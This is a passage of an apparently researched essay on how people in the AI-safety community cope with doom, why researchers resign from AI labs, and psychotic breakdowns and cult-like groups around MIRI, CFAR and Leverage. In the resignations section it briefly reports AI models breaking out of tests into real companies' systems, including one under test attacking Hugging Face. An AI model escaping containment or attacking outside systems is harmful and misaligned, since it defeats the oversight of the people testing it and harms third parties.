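Yudkowsky kept trying to influence events. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and defended candour as a good default. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His pessimism did not lead him to argue that any means were acceptable. When he publicly called for governments to shut down AI development, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed readers to the Q&A in the dignity post as a warning against extreme schemes.

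### Staying sane, three years later

In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, one of the earliest responses to the gloom of April 2022, the LessWrong writer Ruby told people to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) still agreed with that advice but no longer thought it was enough. By then Ruby had an infant daughter and couldn't promise her that she would reach adolescence.

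Ruby separates four questions that the earlier dispute often mixed: what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Ruby is as strict as Yudkowsky about belief, refusing any comfort that depends on a falsehood, but much more permissive about feeling. Ruby considers nearly every emotion tolerable and thinks a person can be sad about extinction and enjoy dinner in the same hour. Ruby accepts changing a feeling by correcting a belief or improving the world, but not by deceiving oneself or filling every hour with distractions. Turner wanted to detach the misery from the forecast, whereas Ruby allows the misery and finds that it then fades more often.

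Ruby also gives a reason to enjoy the present that doesn't depend on optimism. Someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in cash to a fire wouldn't burn the remaining $1,000. Similarly, a person who has lost the prospect of a very long future still has this week to enjoy.

The advice about attention is riskier. Ruby thinks nearly everyone on Earth looks at the danger too little, and deliberately errs towards looking too much. This may help someone who avoids the subject, but a hypervigilant person could take it as permission to check the news again. Ruby recognises this and suggests therapy for people who can't think about anything else.

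In December 2025 the best-known pessimist explained how he coped. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, warned that almost nobody would be able to copy him, and then described three habits:

- He refuses to act out the familiar story of a man driven mad by the approaching end of the world, which he considers a cliché.
- He doesn't make the catastrophe about himself. He recalled someone who wrongly believed they were close to building human-level AI, met him, and then began agonising about having almost destroyed the world. In his view they had found a new way to be the main character.
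- He simply decides to stay sane.

Yudkowsky explains the third habit by describing how he can sometimes get out of bed. He pictures himself doing so a few seconds from now and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. He thinks some breakdowns work the same way. A person who keeps telling herself that anyone would fall apart under such pressure may be making a plan to fall apart. He therefore refuses to picture himself doing anything stupid or dramatic when the news gets worse.

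He calls going crazy because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning that there is hope of solving it and nobody should feel bad about not having solved it yet. He makes an exception for trouble caused by brain chemistry, where medication may work faster and better than clear thinking. But people can't easily tell which kind of trouble they have, so someone with severe depression might spend months trying to decide their way out of it.

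The replies were mixed. Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the post, had caught himself drifting into melodrama about extinction and found it useful to remember that he could just stop. Another commenter had once asked a friend whether she had considered not being anorexic. Two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her, though he expected such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position.

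Kaj Sotala objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. Someone whose sense of purpose depends on leaving a mark on a world that outlasts her can avoid melodrama and still not know how to spend her time. The 2022 post was better on this point because it gave readers something to aim for.

The three habits also don't help much with ordinary fear. One reader was not dramatic or self-absorbed and did not intend to go insane, but he was very anxious about everyone dying. He had been reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about extinction risks, before bed and sleeping badly, until his girlfriend suggested that the two might be connected. He stopped reading it and slept well again.

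### What happens when the forecast changes

All these writers ask people to be honest about the danger, but they did not all base their advice on the same forecast. Their advice differs most in how well it would still apply if the odds changed a lot.

| Stance | What to believe | What to feel | If the forecast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Survival is very unlikely | Regret, with pride in small gains | The points still work, but talk of dying suits only bad odds |
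| Ladish | The odds are long, but there may be outs | Hope and concentration | The list of outs needs revising |
| Turner | Whatever the evidence supports | Whatever makes one strong and happy | Mood need not follow |
| Soares | Everything may be lost | Resolve without guilt | Resolve lasts while anything is worth saving |
| Sabien | Effort may not be enough | Grief without self-reproach | The best action may change, but not the standard |
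| Ruby | An honest estimate, including the uncertainty | Whatever comes | Feelings may change with the belief |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | The world is visibly closer to ending | Whatever comes, without drama | The decision to stay sane stands |

The dignity points a project earns don't depend on how likely survival was to begin with. A project that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1 always earns about 0.14 bits, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if that chance starts at 1%, compared with 0.9 points at 10% and 2.3 points at 60%. The score would therefore protect a researcher's morale after bad news, but after good news it wouldn't reflect that her work had become far more valuable. Ruby mentions the idea of a trade between one's possible selves, in which the self in a world where effort makes a difference works harder and the self in a nearly hopeless world spends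 more time on hobbies.

People who have organised their feelings around bad news may find it hard to accept good news. Ruby is tempted to settle on a high p(doom), because certainty can be easier to bear than doubt, and a person without hope has less to lose from the next alarming headline. *Varieties of Doom* describes people who stop believing in one terrible outcome and shift their anxiety to another. Both are personal observations, but they suggest that a more hopeful forecast alone may not bring much relief.

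Yudkowsky's 2025 post also has little to offer people who never shared his pessimism. One sympathetic reader, who worried about losing control to superintelligent AI but was nowhere near 99% sure of doom, questioned its framing. Someone who thinks survival is more likely than not needs a way to live with uncertainty, but advice on staying sane "as the world ends" assumes the outcome is certain.

Sabien's and Turner's stances need the least revision, because neither ties a person's wellbeing to a particular number. Ladish's needs the most, because any out that depends on twenty more years of preparation becomes much less promising if timelines shorten. An FAQ from August 2026 that links to Ladish's post discusses one such out, reprogenetics (the use of genetic technology in human reproduction), and whether human-level AI is coming too soon for it to help. Someone who had pinned their hopes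 on such a plan would have to decide whether to keep it as a bet on slower progress or look for another out.

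## Why people leave, and what their departures show

Nearly all the writers who argued over dignity meant to keep working on AI risk. Other people stop, or resign from the company where they did that work. In Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but considering it is much easier than doing it. Outsiders learn about the people who leave mainly from what those people choose to publish, and a few of their letters have reached very large audiences.

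### Reasons for leaving

People often leave because they are exhausted, have lost hope that the work will help, object morally to what their employer is doing, or think they could do more good elsewhere. These reasons can look alike from outside, since in every case a researcher resigns and says that AI worries her. Asking what would have persuaded her to stay helps distinguish them.

Suppose Ruth, the imaginary model tester, resigns. If she is exhausted, her manager might keep her by offering three months' leave and banning weekend testing. If she has lost hope, leave won't help, but she might stay if Parliament gave testers the power to block a release. A moral objection is harder to meet. If Ruth worked at a frontier lab and thought it wrong to build such models at all, a pay rise would probably insult her. If she is leaving for a job with a parliamentary committee, where her reports would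 have more influence, she may be happy and hold no grudge.

People who leave usually give a mix of these reasons. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this no longer works now that AI is so capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Besides objecting to how his employer behaved, he described a company sprinting from one launch to the next. He had been there for three and a half years and had handled the safety reports for twelve model launches, according to the Chinese site Huxiu, and he and his colleagues barely had time to consider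 fundamental changes.

Robinson's complaint was about OpenAI's pace, and his published reasons don't establish that he was burnt out. A safety team with no time to think is a problem for the company even when its members are well. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, so he wasn't accusing them of bad faith. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. None of that directly addresses pace, although Constantin notes that in the same week the company shelved a launch after the model failed its safety tests.

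### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Public resignations over safety became familiar in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, left in May. He wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He had evidently not given up on the research, since he joined Anthropic within weeks to continue it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had done governance research at OpenAI since 2022, also left that year. He later said its leaders were good at listening to concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. OpenAI had required departing staff to promise not to disparage the company or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, but eventually kept his shares. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter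 warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Several people had joined Anthropic because they thought it more careful, but Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research team, left in February 2026. He posted his letter to colleagues, and news reports highlighted his statement that "the world is in peril". He wrote that the peril came from a whole series of connected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

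Sharma's criticism of his employer was much milder than Leike's. He said he had achieved what he wanted to there, and listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He was thinking of studying poetry and planned to move back to Britain and stay out of public view for a while. None of the four reasons fully explains his departure. People in every profession sometimes finish a piece of work and want a different life, and someone who has spent two years on catastrophic risks may want one too, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the risk.

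Letters of this type had become so recognisable that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, joked about them. In his version, which Huxiu quotes, someone leaving an AI company has stared into the endless night and seen shapes in it, asks everyone to be kind to one another, and goes off to study philosophy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew much wider attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton with a background in mathematics, worked on pretraining rather than alignment. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, and research on it makes models more capable. He had started at OpenAI in 2023 and moved in May 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Four months later he left both the company and the AI industry.

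Coxon worked on pretraining, so his exit is not evidence that alignment researchers are abandoning their work. It leaves Anthropic with one fewer person making AI powerful, rather than one fewer trying to make it safe. Someone who shares his fears might count that as a small gain, at least until Anthropic hires a replacement.

Revkin (2026) reprinted the full post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving AI systems would do the research that produces their successors. He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

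Coxon then asked why such people keep building it, and gave a different answer for each company. He thought many OpenAI staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He thought only extraordinary confidence that no better course was available would justify trying to solve alignment at top speed.

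Coxon was optimistic that companies and governments could coordinate, and his post does not read like despair. He thought the summer's incidents, in which an AI model under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, had made agreements between American labs more likely. He was less confident about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He had tried a quieter method first. HuffPost Greece reported that he was among about 1,000 AI researchers who had recently signed a statement asking governments to coordinate.

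Fear played some part. According to Huxiu's summary of his October interview with *New York Magazine*, Coxon recalled that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He knew that the industry was important, but felt he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. Later he looked at what the next round of models was expected to do and realised that he might be really frightened of them, or of the ones after. Researchers still had to supply the models with ideas, but he expected that a coming generation might have equally good ideas of its own, and this frightened him.

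Coxon decided to resign after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some people in the conversation no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and expected international cooperation even less. Coxon had always assumed that all of society would be taking the question seriously by the time superintelligence was close. He said he didn't want to be part of this, so he would resign and then probably tell people, and he had no idea what he would do after that.

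He had a moral objection and was afraid, but he had no better job in mind and did not mention being tired. He gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but did not believe any company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, neither of which a manager could have offered him.

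### The replies from people who stayed

Resignation letters about AI risk were not new, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time two senior people still working at the company publicly supported much of the letter. One was Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one, but he described the risk from current models as low.

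The other was Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers had methods that could nudge an AI towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align it.

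Neither man endorsed everything in the post. Coxon had said that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, whereas Hubinger's figure covers ten years. "Trying its best" is also a kinder description of Anthropic than "gambling with our lives", and both men kept their jobs. As Stanciuc (2026) observes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether the company's reasoning is good enough to justify staying.

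That disagreement makes it hard to infer anyone's p(doom) from their resignation. Someone who puts it at 10% may leave because he thinks no private company should take that chance, while a colleague with the same estimate may stay because she thinks leaving would raise it to 11%.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which is roughly what Coxon denied. Readers therefore had to infer Anthropic's view from posts by two employees, only one of whom had made clear whether he spoke for the company.

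### Why it spread so far

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the timing explains most of this. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they drew attention within the community and then faded. By September, conditions had changed. AI models had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Many people outside the industry were starting to wonder whether they should care about AI, and a frightening story was easy for them to follow.

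Coxon's post also had some organisation behind it. He had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups that morning and asked them to share the post. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert considers all this ordinary opportunism, though it looked like a well-run campaign. He thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected anything like the response.

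Lambert is a useful witness to Coxon's sincerity because he doesn't share Coxon's fears. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he does worry about disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He still concluded that Coxon was acting in good faith, and he disapproved of people who had attacked Coxon personally.

His explanation for the spread is plausible but hard to test, because so much happened at once. The support from Hubinger and Marks may have mattered as much as the dry ground, since it stopped anyone from dismissing Coxon as one disgruntled young man. Money may also have helped, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the investor Azeem Azhar as saying that an honest company would have to list the risk in its prospectus.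 Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

Whatever the cause, the size of the audience is weak evidence of how strong Coxon's argument was or how unusual his view was. If he had posted the same words in a quiet week in 2024, perhaps only people who already agreed with him would have read them.

### Eight people who had left

On 5 October, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. Their reasons varied more than the headlines about Coxon suggest. Some feared that people would lose control of the technology. Others opposed work with the military, or thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside a company. The quotations in Huxiu's summary are Chinese translations, so their exact wording is uncertain. Eight people who agreed to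 talk to a magazine are also not a representative sample of everyone who left.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including time on the superalignment team, before moving to Anthropic in 2024 and later leaving there too. He thought the two companies used opposite arguments to justify building more powerful AI. In his view, OpenAI emphasized AI's enormous benefits, which gave it a reason to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasized the risks but needed its competitors to be the villains to justify staying ahead of them.

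Kokotajlo called this kind of reasoning moral debt. A company gathers power now by advancing a technology it considers dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later, for example by pushing for sensible regulation. It can put off keeping the promise as long as a competitor is still moving, so a researcher waiting inside the company has no date on which to conclude that the promise won't be kept. Losing trust in an employer this way is close to losing hope, but the researcher may still think that AI safety can succeed.

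Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI, worried more about economic disruption than extinction. She thought safety debates had concentrated on present harms such as bias and on the distant end of humanity, and had neglected the economic shock in between. She expected the transition to be painful and wanted it to be gentler. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation to audit AI companies from outside, because he did not want them auditing themselves. He could hardly have done that from inside OpenAI, so his case is the clearest example of someone leaving to do more elsewhere.

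The interviews also give reasons why people stay. Coxon said working at a lab was one way to cope with feeling powerless, because people who can watch the next model being trained feel involved and therefore a little safer. Kokotajlo remembered that as he was leaving, a researcher told him he was nothing now and asked who would protect him. People who leave give up a salary, colleagues and inside information at once. Those prone to checking the news may find it harder to stop once they no longer hear things at work.

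Politeness can also make it easier to stay. Coxon described video calls at Anthropic in which one person could gently tell the others that they were about to lead the world to ruin, and then everyone said goodbye and hung up. A workplace that welcomes criticism is more pleasant than one that punishes it, but Kokotajlo, who had the same experience at OpenAI, came to see such politeness as a way of absorbing objections.

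### Leaving without alarm

Magazines never write about most people who stop doing alignment research. Richard Möhn published one of the few detailed first-person accounts, *I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay*, in 2020, after four years of trying unsuccessfully to become an alignment researcher. He did not complain about how anyone had treated him, thought he was the only one who should have done things differently, and told other people not to follow his example. Hardly anyone outside the community has heard of him, perhaps because he didn't warn of a catastrophe or accuse an employer.

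Others who left quietly seem better off for going, such as the former researcher with the relaxed machine learning job and the PhD student whom Tobes met. Quiet exits may well far outnumber public ones. By MATS's figures, about a fifth of its former fellows are no longer in AI safety, and so far as anyone can tell, few of them published a warning. Some must have failed to find a job. Others presumably got a better offer, lost interest, had children or moved to a town where nobody does this work. People who leave for these reasons have little reason to write a post about it, particularly if they might want to come back.

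Exhaustion is probably under-reported for a similar reason. It is safer to tell a future employer about resigning on principle than about being unable to cope, and someone who left for both reasons can truthfully write only about the first. Someone who read only the public letters would conclude that nearly everyone leaves over ethics and hardly anyone from exhaustion, which is hard to reconcile with the number of people in Greenberg's survey who had experienced burnout.

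### How many leave, and what the others think

Public resignation letters don't show how many people are leaving. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and normally loses about 15 a year, even when nothing is wrong. If three of those who leave publish alarming letters, newspapers may describe an exodus in a year when only ten people left. Even a real increase in departures could be chance. If each researcher has a 15% chance of leaving, 20 or more will leave in about one year out of ten.

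Finding out whether safety staff are leaving unusually fast would require the number of departures from each team over several years, and the same figures for engineers at the same company and for similar teams at firms that don't work on AI. The count should also separate people who leave the field from people who change employers, such as Leike, who stayed in AI safety when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The labs must have their own figures, but there seems to be no public dataset of this kind.

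Financial incentives distort the timing of departures. According to Nolan, Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion when Coxon resigned. Employees with shares had a strong reason to delay resigning until they could sell them. If many people left soon after a company went public, some would be acting on objections they had held for a year, and others would be leaving because they had become rich. Before 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could also keep former employees quiet, so the scarcity of public criticism in those years doesn't show that people left content.

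Most people who worry stay in their jobs. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and only a handful have publicly resigned since. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) presented the two statements together. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers leading a revolt from inside their companies.

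Signatures are also a biased sample, because people who think the pace is fine had no letter to sign. Lambert believes that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. Marks says senior staff are the most concerned. He is well placed to notice, but he works on oversight and may mostly talk to colleagues whose job is to think about danger. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab, including pretraining teams and sales staff, could measure how worried they are, whether they have thought of leaving, and why they stay. It would also include people who have no strong opinion about extinction and are mainly deciding whether to take another job.

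## Psychotic breakdowns, closed groups and violence

Most people who are frightened of AI stay anxious, wear themselves out or change jobs. A handful of people in or near the community have lost touch with reality, and members of one small breakaway group face murder charges. Outsiders often hear about these rare cases first, but the cases alone don't prove that fear of AI was the cause. That would require knowing how many of these people would have broken down anyway and what else was going on in their lives.

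Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding false beliefs that no evidence can shift. Believing that AI may kill everyone by 2035 is not in itself a sign of psychosis, since some experts believe it too, but someone who thinks she has already ruined the world by moving her arm is probably psychotic. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so the breakdowns and the killings need separate explanations.

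### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

The best-known account is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). After a master's degree at Stanford, she turned down a job at Google and took a lower-paid one at MIRI, where she worked on alignment from 2015 to 2017. She enjoyed the mathematics and made many friends there. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught workshops on clear thinking to much the same community.

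In October 2017 she had a psychotic break after losing days of sleep and taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was catatonic because she feared that any movement would hurt the people around her. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house. Four years later she had still not fully recovered from the depression that followed.

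Taylor mostly blames her breakdown on the way people around her handled a high p(doom), and doesn't claim that the belief itself drove her mad. In early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading others that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. MIRI then became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case it was secret. When Taylor wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that open discussion could make it arrive sooner. She thought it unsurprising that, after more than a year of treating a blog post as something that might help to destroy the world, she began to fear her own thoughts.

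Such warnings were also hard to check, because the evidence for them was often secret. Meanwhile, Taylor took on more and more responsibility. She noted the ways other people weren't good enough to solve the alignment problem, and concluded that solving it was her job alone.

In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she added that her job had required her to think seriously about an AI that might torture enormous numbers of people. She called her delusion of having created hell a natural extension of that work. One reader objected that probably no more than one in twenty people who know of such scenarios come to fear that they might personally cause one, so something else must explain why she did. Taylor's visions of hell are also weak evidence that thinking about AI made her ill, because people build delusions out of whatever is around them. A man who thinks the police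 have bugged his teeth, for example, did not necessarily fall ill because of the police.

The forecast that alarmed her colleagues has proved fairly accurate. Her belief in it became part of an illness only when she felt that she was personally causing the catastrophe.

Taylor knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, including one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another man, who had attended CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. She also mentioned two suicides in the wider Berkeley community. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI when she wrote, replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered.

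### Scott Alexander's rival explanation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's most popular bloggers, wrote under Taylor's post that she had left out something important. He thought most of the people who broke down were connected more to Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics, than to MIRI itself. Alexander said Vassar's circle considered ordinary society hopelessly corrupt and tried to free people from it through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. He also said the circle discouraged people from seeking psychiatric treatment. He admitted he lacked hard evidence for some of this, and he did not think Vassar was causing harm on purpose.

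Vassar disagreed, and Alexander updated his comment after talking to him. They agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community's social network. That part included some people Vassar had influenced, though he may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, which Vassar denied.

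Taylor's second essay partly answered Alexander. She had taken psychedelics and distrusted people at work before she talked to Vassar at length, and she found it a relief to discuss the distrust with him. When she fell ill, mutual friends looked after her at home for a week and then, in contact with Vassar, sent her to hospital, which she later thought reasonable. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked to him a good deal also said he was not the main cause. She guessed, though she called this highly uncertain, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more than Vassar, but she thought structural causes mattered more than individuals.

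| Possible cause | Taylor | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy at MIRI | Contributed, and kept her from checking what people told her | No part of his explanation |
| Beliefs about AI | Contributed, because she felt able to cause immense harm | No part of his explanation |
| Psychedelics | Part of the breakdown, but she had begun taking them earlier | A large part, combined with paranoia |
| Michael Vassar | A small share of many influences | At first the main link between cases, later perhaps an unwitting source of ideas |
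| Reaction to strange ideas | People called her crazy when they should have talked the ideas through | MIRI was right to be worried and to point her towards a doctor |

By December, Alexander's comment had 382 points on LessWrong, while Taylor's post had fallen from more than 200 to 61. Judging by the votes, readers preferred Alexander's explanation. People who admire an institution find it easier to blame a man who has left it than the institution itself.

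Taylor also found a contradiction in Alexander's argument. Leverage Research, another organisation in the area, had become notorious because some of its members believed that people could plant harmful mental objects in one another. Rationalists thought this absurd, but some of them now blamed Vassar for causing psychosis through conversation, even in people who had mainly talked to his friends. Vassar can explain the cluster only if people have a lot of power to harm each other's minds, and in that case the worries at Leverage were less silly than they sounded. Alexander conceded that he was being somewhat inconsistent, and said he preferred that to settling the question too early.

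Another commenter suggested a less mysterious mechanism. Many members think of themselves as good people because they work on alignment or give to effective charities. Vassar argued persuasively that such work was largely a sham. Someone who had built her whole identity on it and came to agree with him might conclude that she was evil, and several people who broke down had described themselves that way. If this is right, the people most committed to the cause should have been the most vulnerable, but nobody seems to have checked whether they were.

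The evidence is strongest for drugs and lost sleep. Either can set off psychosis in people who have never thought about AI, and Taylor reports both in her own case. Secrecy and fear may have contributed less directly, by keeping her awake or making it harder to tell a colleague what she was thinking. She was recalling a time when she was severely ill, and no one could separate these influences using her memories alone. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum copy of a 2023 Bloomberg article, says some AI researchers believed that stress about the apocalypse was contributing to psychotic breaks. Taylor lists such stress as only one of several influences.

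Even the number of cases is disputed. A pseudonymous commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with the CFAR and MIRI team became psychotic without listening to Vassar's ideas. Someone with inside knowledge of CFAR could not tell who these people were, and called several of the commenter's other claims flatly false.

### How many cases would occur by chance

Some people in any large group will become psychotic, whatever they believe about AI. International studies typically find about 25 to 30 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. At that rate, one would expect five or six cases over ten years in a community of 2,000 people, and anything from two to ten could easily occur by chance. A journalist could therefore report accurately on six members who had broken down over that decade without having found an unusual rate of psychosis.

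An estimate of five or six cases may be too low, because the community is young and psychotic disorders most often begin in the late teens and twenties. If the rate for its members were twice as high, the estimate would be about eleven.

The cases Taylor described are harder to attribute to chance because they occurred within about three years and in a smaller circle. There were five, counting Taylor, the three other hospital patients and the man who went to jail. The table shows the probability of five or more cases in circles of different sizes, at 30 new cases per 100,000 people a year and at twice that rate.

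| People in the circle | Cases expected in three years | Chance of five or more | Chance at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 4% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.45 | 1 in 9,400 | 1 in 430 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

Whether chance could explain the five cases depends almost entirely on who counts as part of the circle. Chance is not a credible explanation if the circle was a couple of hundred colleagues and close friends, but the cases could be bad luck if it included everyone who had been to a CFAR workshop or a few parties in Berkeley. Taylor decided whom to include after she knew who had fallen ill, which makes a cluster look more surprising than it is.

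The count is also uncertain, because people go into psychiatric hospitals for depression and other conditions, and Taylor didn't give a diagnosis for each of the three others. If only three of the five had a new psychotic disorder, the figure for a circle of 500 would rise from 1 in 9,400 to about 1 in 90.

Alexander and Vassar disagreed about much else, but both thought the cases were related, and they may well have been. Even if there were more cases than chance would predict, that would show only that these people had something in common. They might have taken the same drugs, lost sleep in the same houses, or been unusually vulnerable before they arrived. One way to find out whether fear of AI played a part would be to compare them with friends who took the same drugs and lost as much sleep but did not expect a catastrophe.

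### How a group closes itself off

Taylor's critics and defenders were arguing about a loose social circle, but in some smaller groups connected to it, people depended on one another for almost everything. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) counted perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups that had developed very strange beliefs, including Leverage, the Zizians, and a camp at the Burning Man festival called Black Lotus. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, as well as others who remembered the community's early days. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They may have spoken more frankly to a friend, but they were not a random sample.

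In Brennan's account, trouble tends to start with newcomers' hopes. Yudkowsky's early essays seem to offer an art of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in deciding humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the groups that went wrong were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay rent in the Bay Area. Some, particularly transgender members, had lost their families' support. It was harder for them to leave if someone treated them badly.

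Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist, but most people can't get a job in AI safety, so they attach themselves to any project that might help. If their own depression or procrastination seems to be keeping them from saving the world, they will try almost anything to cure it. The leader of Black Lotus exploited this by convincing some people that he would achieve fantastic things as soon as he stopped being depressed, and therefore that no amount of their time, money or emotional energy was too much to spend on him.

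The group then turns its attention to itself. At Leverage, researchers held "debugging" sessions, in which one person probed another's mind for hidden motives and obstacles, sometimes for six hours or more. One of Brennan's interviewees remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed a selfish intention to let comrades down. The group can't check such conclusions against anything outside the room, the way a programmer can check code by running it. Leverage researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that could pass between people. Over time, many came to believe that the occult was real, and rival factions used rituals to fight each other.

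Leverage also became its researchers' employer, home and therapist. They lived together, which saved money, and mostly socialised with and dated one another. The organisation provided meals and transport, dealt with their post, and looked after members who had a crisis during debugging. Each of these arrangements was convenient or kind, but together they meant that a researcher who fell out with her trainer could lose her income, her room, her friends and the person she confided in within a week. Zoe Curzi, a former member whose account prompted Taylor to write hers, said trainers did deep psychological work with people they lived with or made funding decisions about. Some researchers found themselves helpless when they left.

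Outsiders unintentionally made the isolation worse. Leverage had a bad reputation, and its staff went to fewer parties because they had to defend it whenever someone asked what they did. Inside the organisation, research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the more sensible groups could not see what was going wrong in the others. People also lose an ordinary check on their beliefs when they hear the same view from everyone they live with.

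Other people in similar circumstances came to no harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house where people shared his beliefs. On tired mornings he told himself that the whole future of the observable universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan thinks the important difference was that his community helped him learn real skills, become less depressed and reach a more stable position. Similarly, the Leverage team that was starting a cryptocurrency stayed saner than the teams that spent ten hours at a time debugging each other.

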